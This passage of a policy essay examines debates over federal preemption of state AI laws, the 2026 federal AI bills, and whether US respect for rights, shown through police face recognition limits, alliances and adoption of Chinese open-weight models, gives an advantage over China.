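Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) agrees that preemption would in principle give developers consistent rules and simpler compliance, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. S&P Global (2025) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. The estimate comes from an industry group, and it covers savings to the government rather than what a start-up would pay to comply.

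Fu and Phillips-Robins divide the question more usefully, between building models and using them. A large model is expensive to build but is built once for the whole country, so a single rule makes sense. Uses such as screening mortgage applications fall in areas that states have long regulated. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the feared conflict had not arrived as of September 2025. Forty-one states had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, mostly narrow ones on subjects such as sexual deepfakes and political advertising, and only Colorado had put broad duties on developers. On this division, the case for overriding the states is weakest for hiring tools, where Givens's argument for rules is strongest.

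They also found that Congress has usually replaced the state laws it overrode. With food labels, for example, it wrote tough national rules that states could enforce but not change. The 2025 moratorium offered no replacement. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, it was meant to prevent fragmentation and give Congress time to write a national framework. But ten years is a long time to wait for a framework, and the moratorium would have removed some of the pressure on Congress to finish one.

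Givens told the IAPP retreat that people could see the moratorium as a ten-year "free pass." She said states could not lose the right to protect their citizens "if people at the federal or harmonized level aren't doing so." The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Continues to Oppose Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) says there is "no acceptable version" of a moratorium, because Congress had not passed protections of its own. In reply to Thierer and Kevin Frazier, who wanted Congress to preempt state laws, the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* likewise argues that the alternative to a patchwork of state laws is almost no lasting federal law.

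When Trump issued the December 2025 order, Givens encouraged the states to keep regulating AI. In a statement quoted in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), she added that "only Congress can preempt state laws" and that it had twice rightly declined to. She called preemption "misguided and unpopular", but her remark at the retreat leaves room for a compromise. If she objects because nobody in Washington is protecting people, a strong federal law would address much of her objection, and in 2023 she asked Congress for national baselines.

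### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have set federal rules on catastrophic risks and in return, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that federal preemption of state AI laws would need bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved.

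Few of the states' defenders liked the compromise. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition letter, accepts that parts of the draft were worthwhile but calls the ban on state regulation its central provision and the rest "wrapping." The coalition wanted federal minimum standards that states could add to. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but thought its preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good. The Center for Data Innovation was more favorable, calling the core of the bill "a step in the right direction," according to ITIF's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

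By December 2026 the main proposals had moved toward the coalition's position. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three. None was law as of December 4, and none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One is a revision of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

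All three target frontier AI, which Givens's 2023 list covers in one example under its third step. They would do little to help a shop owner judge a résumé screener. The owner would still depend mainly on state law and on whatever the vendor chose to disclose.

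## The argument that respect for rights is an advantage over China

Givens says much less about China than about trust, and her October 2023 statement to senators discusses China in only one paragraph. She noted that much had been written about how American AI policy must compete with China, and said there was "no clearer way" for the United States to distinguish itself than by showing how a democracy uses AI while respecting its people's rights. She was introducing her proposal for the government's own use of AI, so she was comparing how the two governments treat people rather than how fast their companies build models.

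The China-race claim is about that speed, so her reply does not contradict it. American rules could slow American firms, and respect for rights could still be the best way to differ from China. To call it an advantage, someone has to explain what it gains for the United States. There are three answers, which are easy to run together:

- It makes American leadership worth having. A country that led in AI but used it as China's police do would have won little that Americans value.
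- It wins allies, talented immigrants and influence over international standards.
- It wins customers, because people prefer technology they can trust.

Givens holds that respect for rights makes leadership in AI worth having. In October 2023 she quoted a letter from almost 90 public interest groups, which said that a true global leader in AI "must lead in responsible, rights-respecting innovation." If leadership includes respect for rights by definition, no evidence about Chinese models can refute this argument, but it also won't persuade a senator who measures leadership by what the models can do.

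Givens made part of the case about allies and standards in 2023 and again in 2025. Another witness made the point about talent. Her argument about customers is that trust leads to adoption, but in her statements about China she does not predict that foreign buyers will choose American AI because it respects rights.

### Police face recognition

Her June 2023 testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee shows what the contrast could mean in practice. Givens began with Iran, where the authorities used face recognition to identify people protesting the death of Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman arrested over her hijab. Police texted demonstrators that they had been seen and should stay away from further protests. Officials also planned to find women who wore the hijab "incorrectly", and a member of parliament said the penalties could include blocked bank accounts. Iranians need a biometric identity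 card to open an account or collect a pension, so the government could carry out that threat. Givens said the Chinese government used face recognition in its treatment of the Uyghur minority and to shame jaywalkers in public.

She then gave American examples. In 2020, police in several Florida cities used face recognition to identify and catalog peaceful Black Lives Matter protesters. In Baltimore, after the death of Freddie Gray, police scanned a crowd of protesters to find people with outstanding warrants for unrelated offenses and arrested them on the spot. More than 3,000 federal, state and local agencies had used Clearview AI, a company that claims to have gathered over 20 billion photographs from the internet.

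Givens told the senators that face recognition harms people when it makes mistakes, but is "dangerous in an entirely different way when it works well." Randal Reid spent six days in a Georgia jail because of a false match. Some errors come from the software, which misidentifies women and people of color more often, and some from the police. New York detectives who lacked a good picture of a suspect once submitted a photo of an actor he resembled. Better testing would reduce such errors but would also give police a better tool for tracking protesters. So testing and disclosure, the main remedies Givens proposes for hiring tools, would not be enough for face recognition.

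She presented six limits that CDT wanted Congress to place on police:

- Police would need a warrant, based on probable cause that the person they want to identify committed a crime. There would be narrow exceptions, such as identifying victims.
- They could use the technology only to investigate serious crimes, a restriction that federal law has placed on wiretaps for over 50 years.
- They would have to tell people they arrest that they had used it.
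- They could not arrest anyone on the strength of a match alone.
- They could not scan everyone who passes a camera. In pilot programs of such scans, 81 to 96 percent of matches were false.
- Independent testers would check the software in realistic conditions, and police could use only the most accurate algorithms, with no differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

CDT also supported a moratorium while lawmakers worked out the restrictions. The warrant rule would have stopped the Florida police from cataloging peaceful protesters, and the ban on untargeted scans would have applied to scans of the Baltimore crowd. The ban on relying on a match alone was meant for cases like Reid's.

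At the same hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn described China's use of AI for surveillance and warned that regulating AI out of existence would help China, according to Crowell's *US Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Givens's six limits do not conflict with that warning. Some vendors would lose sales to police departments, but every company would remain free to build a better model. China may get better at identifying people in crowds because its police do it more, but the United States does not need to match that ability.

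Another witness, Cain (2023), told the senators in *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China's AI Totalitarianism* that American business elites had helped China build its surveillance state. Limits on American police would not address that, so a country that wants to stand apart from China also has to consider what its companies sell there.

### Whether the contrast holds

China regulates its technology companies too. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, pointed to China's growing body of data protection law and its tougher antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent. The analysts it cites don't consider the privacy laws sufficient or assume that officials enforce them well. Since August 2023 China has also required providers of generative AI services offered to the public to prevent discrimination and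 uphold "core socialist values."

These rules weaken the China-race claim, which assumes that Chinese firms face fewer restrictions than American ones. They don't refute it, because a government can burden its companies with rules and still help them on balance. In a joint report, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that state investment funds and subsidized computing power help leading Chinese developers keep operating despite heavy losses.

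China's rules also make it harder for Givens to contrast China with democracies. If Beijing tells companies to protect data and avoid discrimination, a democracy has to distinguish itself through rules that bind the government. Under the limits Givens proposed, a judge could refuse the police a warrant to use face recognition, and a defendant could challenge a match. Face recognition is therefore a better example for her than hiring software, where the two countries' laws might be worded similarly.

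But the example depends on how the American government behaves, and by 2026 that worried Givens. She told Washingtonian about "significant efforts under this administration" to gather and combine information about people for new purposes, including immigration enforcement. She said the government was also weakening the usual checks by firing privacy officers and inspectors general. The magazine itself mentioned that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used AI to scan people's faces and social media accounts.

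Her 2023 argument is still consistent, because she said that Congress "could draw a clear contrast" with autocratic regimes and listed American abuses to show that it had not yet done so. The two countries also still differ. Over a dozen American states had set meaningful limits on face recognition by 2023, and Givens can criticize the government in a magazine. But allies and customers will judge the United States by what it does, so growing surveillance makes it less likely that the country will gain an advantage abroad from respect for rights.

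### Allies, talent and standards

At a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in March 2023, Senator Kyrsten Sinema asked whether the United States should see its values as an asset. She said China's system lends itself to "vacuuming up vast volumes of data" with few privacy protections, so America might lose a contest over the size of datasets. She suggested that its advantage might instead be its values, if it could build them into AI that is transparent, efficient and fair. Givens was a witness at the hearing, but Sinema put the question to the other two witnesses.

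Suresh Venkatasubramanian agreed with her but said the United States was not leading. Europe was writing into law responsible practices that Americans had largely developed.

Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, gave a more practical answer. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and China 18 percent, which leaves 78 percent "up for grabs." The United States attracts far more foreign scientists and engineers than China does, and Matheny said American values draw many of them. He also said that the two countries each account for about 25 percent of the world's research and development spending, but that adding allies raises the American share to about 65 percent. China's share does not rise because it has no technologically strong allies.

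By these figures, America's allies spend 40 percent of the world total, more than the United States, which alone spends about as much as China. That is a good reason to keep allies, but it's weak evidence that AI rules would help to keep them. The figures cover research of every kind, and the alliances are much older than the dispute over AI. Matheny did not estimate how many scientists come for American values and how many for salaries, universities or laboratories. Showing that rights-protecting AI rules are an advantage would require knowing how many allies or scientists the country would gain by adopting the rules or lose by not adopting them.

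Givens herself made the point about allies at the Paris summit in February 2025. She told the Associated Press (2025) that if Americans planned only to "out-innovate everybody else", without norms and support for their partners, American leadership would be "a hollow promise." Her claim that better technology alone does not keep allies is narrower than Matheny's, and it is plausible whether or not China's technology is catching up.

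At the summit, Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing offered to work with other countries to "promote development, safeguard security, and share achievements" in AI, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. Givens called it "stunning" that discussion of safe and reliable AI was left to the Chinese. Two weeks later she told Frazier and colleagues that Zhang had been "oddly talking about ethical AI", as American officials used to. She also noted that nobody from the US AI Safety Institute, the government's center for testing advanced models, had attended. Sixty-one countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The Week's *Paris AI Summit* relays a report that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off.

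Givens said American silence left a "scary vacuum", because the international discussion "just goes on without us." Matheny argued in 2023 that surveillance states would find AI products harder to misuse if international standards put safety, security and privacy first. A country that stays away from the talks has less say over what the standards require.

China has since become more active. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe a diplomatic offensive on AI governance that included a United Nations meeting in May 2026. That supports Givens's warning that the talks would continue, but it does not show that other governments are adopting China's ideas.

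Her account of Paris suggests that American allies were taking over much of the role the United States had left. She praised the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, for a new system under which AI companies report on their testing. She also welcomed Canada's and Japan's decision to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which the Biden administration had helped negotiate. When the United States withdraws, it may therefore lose more influence to its allies than to China. American companies would still have to follow rules that their government had not helped write, though this is not the loss that supporters of the China-race claim fear.

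### American companies that use Chinese models

Better evidence on customers counts against the idea that respect for rights wins them. The House chairmen investigated why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which companies can run on their own computers. They concluded that companies choose these models because they are "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems."

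IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything. Both American companies used Chinese models despite China's record on rights and the possibility that their customers would object.

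European firms may see this the same way. Roland Busch, chief executive of the German company Siemens, said there were "no disadvantages" to using Chinese open-source models to train its specialized AI, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

These companies can separate the software from the Chinese government. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the chairmen accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. A buyer may detest Chinese surveillance and still see no privacy reason to avoid a free model on its own machines. But the chairmen also worry that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that a company can modify and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They fear a repeat of the experience with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.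 Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they warned that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions.

This is also poor evidence for the China-race claim. Congress has passed no general AI law, so federal AI rules can't be why companies turned to Chinese models. The chairmen say companies did so because no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones in price and performance, and they don't blame American regulation in any of their headline findings.

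But price matters to these buyers, so a new rule could help China, depending on whom it binds. If Congress required audits from developers, American developers would have to pay for them, while a Chinese laboratory that gives its model away might ignore the law. A duty on deployers would not have that effect, because a company like Airbnb would have to assess its customer assistant whether the model came from Alibaba or an American company. The rules on employers and public agencies that Givens wants therefore pose less risk of helping China than rules on the developers of open models.

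### Heritage and AI Now on the race

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published an argument similar to Givens's in December 2025. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) argues that China "will beat us if no one uses U.S. technology," not because it has less AI oversight. Dorsey calls trust "a strategic necessity" because America has to persuade people to use AI, whereas China can order them to. Dorsey wants Congress to pass federal standards before it overrides state laws. Givens also links trust to adoption, but Dorsey applies this link directly to competition with China.

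Dorsey cites surveys by the consulting firm KPMG, including one in which 81 percent of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its responsible use. That result is more relevant to Givens's argument than a poll asking whether people want rules, although people may not act as they tell pollsters they would.

Another of Dorsey's figures is a problem for the argument. She reports that 83 percent of people in China see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent in the United States. If so, the Chinese government hardly needs to force people to use AI, and the country with weaker protection for rights has the more enthusiastic public. Some Chinese respondents may have been wary of criticizing a technology their government promotes, but even so, the comparison doesn't show that respect for rights produces trust.

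The Airbnb example also shows that a business can adopt AI without adopting American AI, so rules that made American businesses more confident about AI in general could lead them to use more Chinese models. China cares about adoption too. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), China's idea of "general AI" emphasizes goals such as manufacturing productivity and models suited to particular industries. Givens and Dorsey are right that the contest is partly over adoption, but so far China has competed for users largely on price.

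AI Now objects to any talk of a race with China, arguing that companies and national security officials use it to resist regulation and win public support for large-scale AI development. In his notes for a congressional hearing, Mark Zuckerberg warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese firms. He also said that requiring consent for face recognition risked "falling behind Chinese competitors." In 2021, twelve former defense and intelligence officials signed a warning that antitrust bills could hurt the United States in its competition with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

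These examples are good reasons to be suspicious when a company invokes China, but they don't show that the China-race claim is false, since a company can benefit from a true argument. The facts about the race have also changed. Helen Toner of CSET, a Georgetown research center on security and technology, once argued in Foreign Affairs that fears of regulation letting China overtake the US were overblown, because Chinese AI lagged behind and relied heavily on American research. By November 2026, the House chairmen were warning that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. When the lead is smaller, a given delay uses up a larger share of it.

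Toner's point about reliance is still somewhat persuasive. The chairmen say much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities its developers extracted from American models, partly through fraudulent accounts. If they are right, a rule that slowed the leading American laboratories would also slow the Chinese developers who copy them, though probably not by as much.

Unlike AI Now, Givens did not reject the race with China in her 2023 statements. She told senators that America "can lead the world" and that the government should be "a world leader" in the responsible use of AI. A senator can accept her proposals and still worry about China. But Givens has to show that respect for rights helps America lead, whereas AI Now can defend the same protections even if they bring no advantage over China.
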